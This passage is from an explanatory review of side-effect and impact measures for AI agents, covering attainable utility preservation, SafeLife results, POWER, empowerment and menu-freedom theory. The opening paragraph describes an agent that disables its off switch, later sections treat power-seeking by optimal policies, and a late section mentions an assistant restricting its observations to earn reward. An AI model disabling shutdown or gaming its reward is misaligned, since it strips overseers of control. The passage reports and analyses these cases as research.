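AUP needed planning to leave the off switch alone. A version that learned without a model of its environment disabled the switch because a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. The planning version compares disabling the switch and then doing nothing with doing nothing throughout. People shut the agent down if it does nothing throughout, so the penalty for disabling the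 switch is larger.

### SafeLife and the learned encoder

The next test used SafeLife, a game with a far larger world. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Fragile green patterns lie in its way, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

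SafeLife has billions of states, so learning to optimise a reward function with an independent random number for each one would have taken far too much experience. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* replaces that function with one learned from images. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers shrank the resulting images, converted them to grayscale, and trained a neural network to compress each one into a single number from which another network could roughly reconstruct it. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

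For comparison, the researchers also tried a random projection, a randomly weighted sum of the brightness values with no learned compression. The figures below give side effects as a percentage of those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Learned encoder | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells in a still world | 27.8% | Clearly worse than the encoder |
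| Remove cells in a still world | About 75% | About 100% |
| Create cells in a still world with more green patterns | 63% | Slightly worse than the encoder |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 52% |

AUP with the encoder earned more reward than the unpenalised agent on two tasks, about the same on one, and less on the task with more green patterns. The 27.8% figure may make AUP look somewhat better than it is. In a separate set of runs on the same task, the default settings left just over half of the side effects, and results varied with the levels the researchers generated.

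The encoder is a very coarse state representation, since two images that produce the same number count as the same state for the auxiliary reward. Its training kept whatever helped to reconstruct the images, and nobody chose its output for relevance to green cells. The random projection, which kept an arbitrary mixture of the same pixels, did worse on every task, so the learned compression apparently helped. The paper does not explain why a one-dimensional encoding works.

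Under a simpler penalty, one agent lost reward for every cell that differed from the start of the level. In two of the still worlds it left fewer side effects than AUP, because the number of changed cells there is close to the side-effect score itself. In the world where new cells kept appearing, it wandered and usually earned no reward.

The researchers also let the encoder output 4, 16 or 64 numbers and used random weighted sums of them as auxiliary rewards. For most training-set sizes, more numbers led to more side effects. The researchers suggest that the agent found these rewards harder to learn, so its estimates of what it could attain were probably poor. Their training curves support this explanation, though dilution could also produce the same pattern.

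The room calculation supports the rival explanation. Adding features to the room leaves the unscaled penalty for the vase at 1/6. Weighted sums are additive rewards, and the SafeLife version of AUP has no scaling term, so this kind of dilution should not weaken its penalty either. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by refining the states of a world small enough to compute every Q-value exactly.

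Neither explanation fits very well with the finding that four or eight auxiliary rewards made the agent worse than one did. In the 2019 gridworlds, more rewards had meant fewer side effects.

Later work has tended to keep AUP's basic idea but change the goals. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that learns its true objective only after it has begun to act. They prove that its best policy trades off current reward against the ability to carry out a range of future tasks, and test the idea in two gridworlds. On this account, the auxiliary goals represent a belief about what people might ask for next. Independent rewards over 343,400 states would be an implausible belief about what people might ask for in a room with a vase. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's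 sum of absolute changes but replace the random goals with scorers that a designer chooses, such as smaller models that check an action for safety.

### POWER and permuted rewards

A related theory uses random goals to define power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether capable agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. They define the POWER of a state as the average, over some distribution of reward functions, of the best score an agent could achieve from there:

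POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward attainable from s under reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the POWER of a state in the room is k/(k + 1), where k is the number of states reachable from it. Each shortcut's scaled AUP penalty in the room is therefore the proportion of POWER it destroys. With 171,700 marble arrangements, a robot that breaks the vase keeps 99.9997% of its POWER.

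Turner and colleagues recognise that POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only being switched off, the switched-off state has the most POWER. They therefore look for conclusions that hold for most reward functions, and they define "most" through permutations. A permutation keeps the list of rewards but changes which state receives which one. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it. A statement holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its opposite.

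Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man, which can end with a cherry, with an apple or with a ghost killing the player. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is worth the most in only two of them, so most favour staying alive.

But the permutations act on whatever endings the description distinguishes. Suppose the game stays the same, but its description also records which of four ghosts killed the player, and the player can choose the ghost. The endings are now four deaths and two fruits. If all six have different values, a death has the highest value in 480 of the 720 possible orders, so dying is optimal under most permutations.

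*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* applies its results to a robot in a room with a vase, and suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because doing so reduces the available options. The strength of this tendency also depends on how the states are described. For example, one goal gives a reward of 1 to every state with an intact vase and 0 to every state with a broken one. If the description leaves out the marbles, this goal's orbit has two members, and breaking the vase is a loss under one of them. If the description distinguishes four arrangements of the marbles, there are eight states and 70 ways to place four rewards of 1 among them, and breaking the vase is a loss only in the one case where all four belong to intact states. With ten arrangements, it is a loss in one case out of 184,756. The theorem remains true in every case, since with little discounting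 no member of the orbit makes it a mistake to leave the vase alone for now. But the share of goals that give the robot any reason to leave it alone shrinks as the description distinguishes more arrangements.

Nearly all of the other 69 reward functions are goals that no person would think of, such as one that rewards an intact vase only when exactly two marbles lie on the left and a broken vase only in certain other arrangements. Turner and colleagues note that their notion of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, and that designers may be more likely to specify some than others. Thorstad (2026) separately objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help with a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that agents would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

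Permutations don't have to act on world states, which Turner argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* are the wrong thing to measure. Turner and Tadepalli extend the permutation argument to anything that can determine an agent's choices, using the video game Montezuma's Revenge as their main example. They first consider agents rewarded for the last screen they see, with a separate reward for each possible screen. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, partly because the score and inventory can then show more combinations. For every permutation of these rewards that makes staying best, at least n make leaving best, where n is the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Cropping the score from the screen would probably lower n without changing what the player can do.

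They then consider rewards that are a weighted sum of the items the player is carrying, with one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The permutations now rearrange four weights instead of a vast number of screens. If the agent can explore the first few rooms, swapping the weights of keys and swords turns a goal that keeps it in the first room into one that makes it leave. This guarantees only that at least as many permutations favour leaving as favour staying.

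## Empowerment: how many outcomes an agent can bring about and tell apart

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later senses. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a general measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Empowerment doesn't need the list of states that relative reachability depends on or the list of goals that AUP depends on, but someone must still decide which sensor readings count as different.

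### Bits, mutual information and capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has 3. For a sensor reading S, the general formula is the entropy

H(S) = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s).

The conditional entropy H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about the reading that remains once the agent's action A is known. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which is how much the action reveals about the reading:

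I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to press a button that turns on a lamp. The lamp's state has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the action removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If faulty wiring reverses the result one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the wiring reverses the result half the time, the mutual information is zero.

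Mutual information also depends on how often the robot chooses each action. If the robot never presses the button, the mutual information is zero, although the robot could have controlled the lamp. Empowerment therefore takes the highest mutual information that any set of action probabilities could produce, a quantity that engineers call channel capacity:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Usually A is a sequence of n actions fixed in advance, and S is the reading after the last one. A robot can have high empowerment while standing still, because the formula describes what it could do.

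If every action sequence has one certain result, H(S | A) is zero, and the mutual information is highest when all reachable readings are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can bring about. Csaky (2026) proves this in *Prediction and Empowerment* for any chosen grouping of outcomes, counting reachable groups instead of individual readings.

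### Bits in the room

Suppose the robot in the room can sense the vase's condition and the arrangement of the marbles, and has time to change both. It can bring about 2m different readings, so its empowerment starts at 1 + log₂ m bits. Breaking the vase leaves m readings, a loss of 1 bit. Gluing the marbles leaves two readings, a loss of log₂ m bits.

| m | Empowerment at the start | Loss from breaking the vase | Loss from gluing the marbles | Shortcut with the smaller loss |
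|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Glue |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Break |
| 1,024 | 11 | 1 | 10 | Break |
| 171,700 | 18.4 | 1 | 17.4 | Break |

A robot penalised for losing empowerment makes the same choices here as under the other two measures. But unlike under AUP, the loss for the vase doesn't shrink as m grows. A high enough penalty per bit can therefore make the robot take a harmless detour whenever m is at least 2.

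Because empowerment uses a logarithm, it also handles large numbers of vases better than relative reachability does. If a sensor tracks 100 vases separately, each intact vase adds 1 bit of empowerment, so breaking fifty loses fifty times as much as breaking one. But if the sensor reports only how many are intact, breaking the first vase reduces empowerment by 0.014 bits and breaking the last reduces it by 1 bit.

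Extra detail raises empowerment only where the robot's actions can influence that detail. If the vase can break into any of n patterns and the robot cannot control which, the extra patterns add equally to H(S) and H(S | A), so the vase is still worth 1 bit. Under relative reachability, the penalty in this case fell from 0.19 to 0.002 as n rose from 9 to 999. If the robot can choose the pattern, the loss of empowerment is log₂(n + 1), or about 10 bits for 999 patterns.

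Turner and colleagues mention an earlier proposal, from Dario Amodei and others, to avoid side effects by minimising an agent's empowerment rather than preserving it, on the grounds that an agent with more control tends to cause larger side effects. In the room, this would make both shortcuts more attractive, since each leaves the robot with less control.

### Coarser sensors and the data-processing inequality

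A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If T is a coarser version of the reading S, then

I(A; T) ≤ I(A; S).

Anyone who knows S can work out T, so knowing S leaves no more uncertainty about the action than knowing T does. This holds for every set of action probabilities, so it also holds for the maximum over them. Coarsening a sensor can therefore lower empowerment but cannot raise it.

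Csaky also shows that empowerment can drop by at most the largest uncertainty about the fine outcome that could remain after learning the coarse one. If the marbles have 1,024 possible arrangements, removing them from the sensor's readings lowers the robot's empowerment from 11 bits to 1, and this 10-bit drop is the largest the limit allows. Merging 999 random shard patterns into "broken" doesn't lower empowerment at all, although the limit allows a drop of about 10 bits.

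The inequality applies to one situation at a time, so it does not guarantee that two situations keep their order. Removing the marbles from the sensor lowers the robot's empowerment by 10 bits if the marbles are loose and does not change it if they are glued. That difference is enough to make gluing the better shortcut instead of the worse one.

It also follows that a finer sensor never reduces an agent's empowerment. Cutting every floor square into four adds 2 bits for each marble, or 6 bits in all, if the robot can place marbles that precisely. A robot built to maximise its empowerment would gain more from the sharper camera than it would lose by breaking five vases. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Klyubin's group used simulated evolution to find the sensors that gave an agent the most empowerment. The researchers penalised the agent slightly for each sensor to prevent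 degenerate solutions.

### Choosing what the sensor reports

An agent's empowerment depends partly on what it senses. Salge and colleagues compare two agents, each in a grid with a box it can push. Both can make the same changes to the world, but one senses only its own position and the other also senses the box. Over five steps, the first agent's empowerment is the same everywhere, while the second's is higher near the box, because two routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. If the box cannot move, sensing it makes no difference to empowerment.

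A sensor can also report too much. Suppose the robot's readings include a record of its last ten commands, with five commands to choose from at each step. Every sequence of commands then produces a different reading, so the robot's empowerment is log₂ 5¹⁰, or about 23 bits, in every situation. Since breaking the vase or gluing the marbles no longer lowers its empowerment, this refinement of the sensor removes all protection against either act.

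*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of representation explicit. It describes the state of the world as a list of numbers x and defines what the agent senses as y = Cx. The matrix C selects the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. In the room example, if the rows of C that correspond to the marbles were deleted, gluing the marbles would not reduce the agent's empowerment.

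Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents that each maximised their own empowerment, and the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In another group's earlier study, agents that maximised the number of distinct visual scenes they could reach formed a cohesive flock with a shared heading. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of sensor matters. But the two studies also used different algorithms and kinds of action, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sensor's effect.

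Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, restricted the sensor because an agent can otherwise gain empowerment by disturbing things that it controls but that don't matter. In Crafter, a survival game with 1,345 numbers in each observation, they computed empowerment over the agent's inventory alone, although the agent could still use the whole observation to decide what to do. They left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over health would include being able to make itself ill. Early in training, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. This is impressive for agents with no task reward, but the researchers had already chosen to count only possessions.

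Csaky proves that for any number of bits, there is a world in which an agent that maximises empowerment chooses to control a useless distractor of that size and learns nothing about the hidden facts its task depends on. The distractor could be a large enough board of switches, each connected only to its own lamp.

Csaky also shows that control and learning can limit each other. If everything that passes between an agent and its environment goes through a connection that carries at most b bits, the agent's influence on its observations and the observations' influence on its actions add up to at most b bits. An agent that uses 8 bits of a 10-bit connection to control easy things has at most 2 bits left for evidence that could change what it does.

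### Noise as a choice of resolution

Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, and in a continuous world without noise, empowerment is usually infinite. A single real number can hold unlimited information, so an agent that can set one exactly and read it back exactly has unlimited capacity.

Dividing the range into intervals makes empowerment finite but introduces artefacts, because the value then depends on where the interval boundaries fall. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that can move 0.2 units either way along a uniform line, with positions rounded to whole numbers. From 1.5, it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so its empowerment is 1 bit. From 1.0, it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so its empowerment is zero.

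The usual alternative is to assume a noisy sensor. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, show that adding a little noise to an otherwise predictable system makes empowerment depend on the logarithm of the volume of states the system can reach. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) interprets this volume as the number of options the agent has.

The amount of noise then determines how many outcomes fit into the volume. Three marbles on a floor have six coordinates, and halving the noise in each adds about 6 bits, as cutting every square into four did. If two situations have the same number of controllable coordinates, changing the noise changes both totals by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. But gluing the marbles removes six coordinates and breaking the vase removes none, so as the assumed noise approaches zero, the loss from gluing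 grows without limit while the loss from breaking stays at 1 bit.

Daubt and Redder drop the noise from their formula and multiply a navigation reward by log(cV), where V is the volume a vehicle can reach without a collision and c is a constant the designer sets. Because the logarithm multiplies the reward, c affects what the agent learns. The unit of volume does too, since measuring in centimetres instead of metres has the same effect as multiplying c by a million. On 100 test maps, a simulated drone trained without the logarithm succeeded 82% of the time. With it, the success rate was 89% for c = 10, 92% for c = 1 and 99% for c = 0.5. In the safest case, the drone took about a second longer to clear the obstacle. The method works well for avoiding walls, where reachable space is a good proxy for safety.

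*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows why this need not carry over to other goals. In a continuous world, an agent can have unlimited empowerment even if all the outcomes it can choose among are almost identical. For instance, a robot might be able to place a marble in any of a billion distinguishable positions within one millimetre, but this barely helps with any goal whose reward varies smoothly with position.

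They prove that, in a world with a finite number of states, higher empowerment guarantees some ability to earn rewards that designers specify later. But in the proof, each state gets a separate random reward, as in AUP's gridworlds, so the proof depends on the same choice of states. With every state weighted equally, the proof also sets the variance of each reward equal to the number of states, so the rewards get larger as the description gets finer.

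### How far ahead, and what counts as an action

The number of steps n can change the ranking too. Suppose again that breaking the vase takes one step and rearranging the marbles takes nine. With a horizon of eight steps, the robot cannot rearrange the marbles in time, so gluing them does not reduce its empowerment. With a horizon of ten, gluing them reduces its empowerment by log₂ m bits, and the robot breaks the vase instead if m is greater than 2.

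Empowerment over a very short horizon can miss important differences between states. Salge and colleagues point out that over one step, an agent locked in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. In a maze of 100 squares, empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 reachable squares. With a long enough horizon, the agent can reach every square from every other, so empowerment is the same everywhere.

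Empowerment doesn't always converge as the horizon grows, according to Turner and colleagues. For example, an agent might have to go from a central hall into one of three side rooms and then return. Starting from the hall, it has three possible outcomes after any odd number of steps and only one after any even number. They also object that the formula depends only on the final state. An agent that can choose what happens along the way may therefore have no more empowerment than one that can't.

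Turner and colleagues have also criticised empowerment as "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", but gave no example. Giving the robot several commands that do the same thing would not change its exact capacity, because duplicate commands do not raise the maximum. Duplicates could change an estimate made by trying random commands, since a robot with ten commands for left and one for right would mostly go left.

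The size of each action matters even in an exact calculation. Within a horizon of ten actions, the robot can rearrange the marbles if "rearrange the marbles" is a single action, but it may not be able to if the job takes a hundred motor signals and each signal counts as an action.

As *Scaling Empowered Agents* notes, researchers also disagree about whether the input should be one action, a fixed sequence or a policy that reacts to events. The choice can make a large difference to the measured empowerment. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two buttons turns a lamp on and which turns it off, and the robot sees the result before it presses one. A fixed sequence gives the robot no control over the lamp, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can use a policy that reacts to the coin, it has 1 bit, because it can turn the lamp on or off as required.

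In continuous worlds, the designer must also limit the strength of the actions. Salge and colleagues describe a motorised pendulum that swings itself upright to gain empowerment. If the designer allows the motor more power, the pendulum may stay hanging at the bottom, because the extra power changes how its positions rank by empowerment.

### Estimating a person's empowerment

An assistant could protect a person's empowerment instead of its own. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) argues that this can reveal harm that relative reachability and AUP would miss. If a robot keeps rearranging the marbles and soon undoes whatever the owner does with them, every arrangement can still occur, but the owner no longer influences which one does.

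Calculating a person's empowerment exactly would require knowing how every action changes the probability of every future. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) estimate it from experience. They use the mutual information between the person's current action and a state sampled a random number of steps later, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. They call this "effective empowerment" because it leaves out the maximum over action probabilities. The assistant aims for a high discounted sum of effective empowerment over time.

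The method trains neural networks to produce three representations, each a list of numbers:

- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) describes the current state, the robot's action and the person's action;
- φ′(s, aᴿ) describes the state and the robot's action, without the person's;
- ψ(g) describes a possible future state g.

Training is contrastive. The networks learn to give a high score to a future that really followed and low scores to futures taken from other examples, where a score is the product of two representations, multiplied entry by entry and summed. After ideal training, and apart from a constant, the difference between the two scores is

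(φ − φ′) · ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g | s, aᴿ)].

The difference is positive if the person's action made the future more likely. The assistant receives it as its reward in reinforcement learning, without estimating what the person wants.

Myers and colleagues first tested the method in a gridworld where the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, it did about as well as an older method that estimates empowerment from the spread of random futures, although it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The second test was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a partner trained by imitation:

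| Kitchen layout | Contrastive method | Inferring the partner's reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the more informative comparison, because the other two methods rarely beat it. The contrastive method scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant, so it learned something useful. But no real people took part, and the kitchens contained little besides what the partner needed for cooking.

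In a richer setting, the learned representation ψ would serve as a state representation that nobody chose or inspected, and it would determine which futures count as different. Training does not require it to record every difference. If the positions of people and objects are enough to pick out the real future, training does little to make the networks represent whether a vase is cracked. If an intact vase and a cracked one produce the same ψ, the assistant's reward is the same for both futures.

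Even a perfect estimate of effective empowerment could stay the same when the robot breaks the vase. If the owner would never break it, the vase's condition carries no information about the owner's actions, so it adds nothing to effective empowerment before or after the robot breaks it. Capacity would fall by 1 bit, because it includes the owner's ability to break the vase even if the owner never uses it.

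Myers and colleagues prove that, over long enough horizons, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward of a person who chooses roughly rationally. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread uniformly over reward functions on the states, so it again depends on how someone has divided the world into states. It also assumes that the person and the assistant use the same states. They warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to earn reward without helping.

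### Swapping one option for another

Empowerment depends on how many outcomes are available, not on which ones. Krakovna and colleagues raise this as an objection to penalising an agent for losing empowerment, since the total can stay the same when one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable. In their example, an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which will break at the end of the belt. Its empowerment might not change, so the agent might receive no penalty for destroying the vase.

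The same thing can happen in the room if it also contains a lamp stuck in the off position. An electrician who could repair the lamp is about to leave for good, and the robot can catch the electrician only by taking a path that breaks the vase. If the robot does nothing, it will be able to reach 2m states, because the vase can be intact or broken. If it breaks the vase and the electrician repairs the lamp, it will also be able to reach 2m states, because the lamp can be on or off. Its empowerment is 1 + log₂ m bits either way. Under relative reachability, breaking the vase counts as a loss of 1/4 compared with doing nothing, because it puts m of the 4m possible states out of reach.

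Rewarding the agent for maximising empowerment is no better. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this would discourage irreversible damage but also encourage the agent to interfere, for example by taking away someone's sushi before they can eat it. Maximising a person's empowerment can also lead to interference. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might try to prevent the parents from having a child, even if they would gladly make that choice.

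## Why counting options depends on where states are split

When each action has only one possible result and travel time doesn't matter, each of the three measures depends on how many macrostates the agent can reach. If the agent can reach k of N macrostates, relative reachability uses the share k/N, attainable utility with independent random goals averages k/(k + 1), and empowerment is log₂ k. Under all three, describing the marbles in more detail changed which shortcut the robot took. Any other formula that treats macrostates alike and rewards being able to reach more of them has the same problem.

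### Three conditions that conflict

It seems reasonable to ask three things of an option measure:

- **Equal treatment:** swapping one reachable macrostate for another does not change the score.
- **Sensitivity to number:** if the total number of macrostates stays the same, being able to reach one more of them raises the score.
- **Representation invariance:** splitting a macrostate in two, without any change in the world, does not change the score.

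No measure can satisfy equal treatment, invariance and sensitivity to number together. Equal treatment means that the score depends only on the number of reachable macrostates, k, and the total number, N, so call it f(k, N). If the designer splits a reachable macrostate into two reachable ones, invariance requires f(k + 1, N + 1) = f(k, N). If the designer splits an unreachable macrostate into two unreachable ones instead, invariance requires f(k, N + 1) = f(k, N). So f(k + 1, N + 1) = f(k, N + 1), which means that reaching one more macrostate does not change the score, and this contradicts sensitivity to number.

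Dividing the number of reachable states by the total, as relative reachability does, still gives a result that depends on how states are split. In the room with two marble arrangements, A and B, the robot can reach two of the four macrostates after it has broken the vase, a share of 1/2. Splitting one of those two macrostates into two raises the share to 3/5, and splitting one of the two with an intact vase instead lowers it to 2/5.

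Splitting states differently can change the ranking of situations as well as their scores, which matters even to a designer who cares only about the ranking. With arrangements A and B, breaking the vase and gluing the marbles each leave two macrostates within reach, so equal treatment requires a tie. Suppose the description also records which of two ways an intact vase is facing, and the robot can turn it. Gluing the marbles now leaves three macrostates within reach, while breaking the vase still leaves two, so gluing is better. If the description instead records whether the shards of a broken vase lie by the door or by the window, and the robot can sweep them from one place to the other, breaking leaves four macrostates and gluing leaves three, so breaking is better.

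The three measures satisfy the first two conditions but not invariance. A measure could instead drop equal treatment, for example by weighting each macrostate by the volume of microstates it covers. The two halves of a split macrostate would then have the same total weight as the original. But the matter in a vase can form shards in vastly more ways than it can form a vase, so nearly all the weight would go to macrostates in which the vase is broken, and the robot would incur almost no penalty for breaking it.

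### Ranking menus by size

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. They compare menus, which they call opportunity sets, and ask which menu offers a person more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

- Any two menus with only one option offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
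- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they rank against each other.

Together, the axioms force the ranking to go by size alone, though each sounds harmless. Suppose one option in a menu, x, is replaced with a new option, y. By the first axiom, {x} and {y} offer equal freedom, and by the third, they remain tied as the rest of the menu is added to both, one option at a time. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes a menu's rank. Since a series of swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same size, all menus of the same size tie. By the second axiom, {x, y} is better than {x}, and adding the same options to both preserves this advantage, so a larger menu always beats a smaller one.

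The swapping step corresponds to equal treatment, and the last step corresponds to sensitivity to number. Pattanaik and Xu called the resulting rule naive. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded their proof as a kind of impossibility theorem and thought that at least one of the axioms had to be rejected.

In Pattanaik and Xu's travel example, a menu with only a train offers as much freedom as a menu with only a blue car. If a red car is added to each menu, the third axiom implies that "train or red car" offers as much freedom as "blue car or red car", although the second menu only offers a choice of colour. Pattanaik and Xu blamed the third axiom because it does not account for how similar the new option is to those already on the menu.

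Near-duplicates, such as a red car and a blue car, are a milder form of the splitting problem because they are at least two different things, whereas a split can turn one option into two. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2019) notes that the same person might face both the menu "get insurance or skip it" and the menu "buy insurance, get it free or skip it". He suggests valuing the person's freedom by whichever menu offers the most valuable freedom. This could work if extra detail eventually stopped adding value, but it would not work for a simple count of marble arrangements, because a finer grid always gives a larger count.

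One attempt at a repair measures the distance between options. Under a natural version of this idea, the option that lies furthest from everything already on a menu adds the most freedom, and equally distant options add the same amount. Van Hees shows that this leads to a contradiction with as few as four evenly spaced options, such as holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, if the distance to a menu means the distance to its nearest option:

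1. Start with {1, 4}. Two weeks and three weeks are both one week from the nearest option, so {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} offer equal freedom.
2. Start with {3, 4}. One week is further away than two weeks, so {1, 3, 4} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}.
3. It follows that {1, 2, 4} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}.
4. But start with {2, 4}. One week and three weeks are equally far away, so {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} offer equal freedom.

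He finds similar contradictions for other ways to measure the distance between an option and a menu.

A second repair counts only the options that someone might have reason to choose. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential if removing it from a menu would reduce freedom. One way to test this is to ask whether the option is best according to at least one preference that a reasonable person might have. To compare two menus, Puppe and Xu combine them, find the essential options in the combined menu, and see which original menu contains more of them. If every option is essential, this is the same as counting all the options in each menu.

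Their rule can also rank sets of options in a cycle. Suppose everyone would prefer a new car to any of three old ones, but reasonable people differ about everything else. The three old cars beat two trains by three essential options to two, and the two trains beat the new car by two to one. But the new car beats the three old ones by one to none, because no old car is essential once the new one is available. The rule doesn't solve the near-duplicate problem either, since a red car and a blue car both count in full if people differ slightly about colour.

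### Weighing features instead of counting options

A more successful repair came from the study of biodiversity. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, value a set of species by the features found in it. Each feature f has a weight λ_f of zero or more, and the value of a set S is

v(S) = the sum of λ_f over all features f that at least one member of S has.

Each feature counts once, however many members of a set share it. *Diversity*, a handbook chapter by Nehring and Puppe, illustrates this with whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, so their joint value is the sum of their separate values minus the weight of "mammal", which would otherwise count twice. The joint value of whales and sharks is the sum of their separate values if they share no relevant feature, but if living in the ocean counts as a feature, its weight is subtracted from that sum.

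The same formula applies to the menus of cars and trains. Suppose that rail travel and car travel each have a weight of 5, and that each colour of car has a weight of 1. "Train or red car" is then worth 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, while "blue car or red car" is worth 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If colour has no weight, a menu with only a car is worth 5, even after someone splits "car" into "red car" and "blue car".

Measuring a set of options by the total weight of its distinct features gives up both equal treatment and sensitivity to number, because an option with important features counts for more than others and an option with no new features adds nothing. Simple counting is the special case in which each option has one feature of weight 1 that no other option shares.

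Someone has to supply the weights. Nehring and Puppe add up the weights of the features "deemed relevant in the specific context", and derive those weights from preferences. If a person can rank gambles over which species will survive, and the rankings meet certain consistency conditions, the rankings determine which features matter to that person and how much. In conservation policy, the preferences are society's. In the abstract of *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe use Noah as an example and ask whether a theory can help him construct his preferences.

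Without some prior restriction, this is a lot to ask of Noah. Any group of options could share a feature, so n options allow 2ⁿ − 1 possible features. With ten marble arrangements, the room has 20 macrostates and therefore 1,048,575 possible features. Nehring and Puppe reduce the number by allowing only features that fit a pattern. For example, if body weight is what matters, "weighs between 3 and 5 kilograms" can be a feature but "weighs an odd number of grams" cannot. This is sensible, but someone must again know which patterns are worth having.

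Nehring and Puppe also criticise measures of diversity based on entropy, the quantity from which empowerment is built. These measures sort individuals into types and treat any two individuals as either identical or completely different. They write that having to choose this partition makes the measurement significantly arbitrary.

The formula for v(S), where S is the set of reachable macrostates, is closely related to attainable utility. For each feature f, define a goal that gives a reward of λ_f in every macrostate with that feature and 0 in every other. The best an agent can do on this goal is λ_f if it can reach such a macrostate, and 0 if it can't. The sum of these attainable utilities over all features is v(S).

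### Goals that survive a split

In an online discussion with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, Krakovna found the conditions under which attainable utility and relative reachability are representation-invariant. She first limited which representations have to agree. Without a limit, they would include one that puts the whole world into a single macrostate. No action has any impact under that representation, so an invariant measure would have to be zero everywhere.

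She therefore considered only representations compatible with the true reward function, the one that captures what people want. A compatible representation never merges two microstates that have different true rewards. She calls a measure representation-invariant if it has the same value under every compatible representation. The coarsest compatible representation, R, merges all microstates that have the same true reward.

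Suppose the owner of the room cares only about whether the vase is intact. R then has two macrostates, intact and broken, and leaves out the marbles. A random goal over R assigns one number to each macrostate. If the designer refines the description to include four arrangements of the marbles, all four macrostates with an intact vase still get the number for "intact", and all four with a broken vase still get the number for "broken". Breaking the vase and gluing the marbles therefore affect the robot's ability to pursue this goal exactly as they did before.

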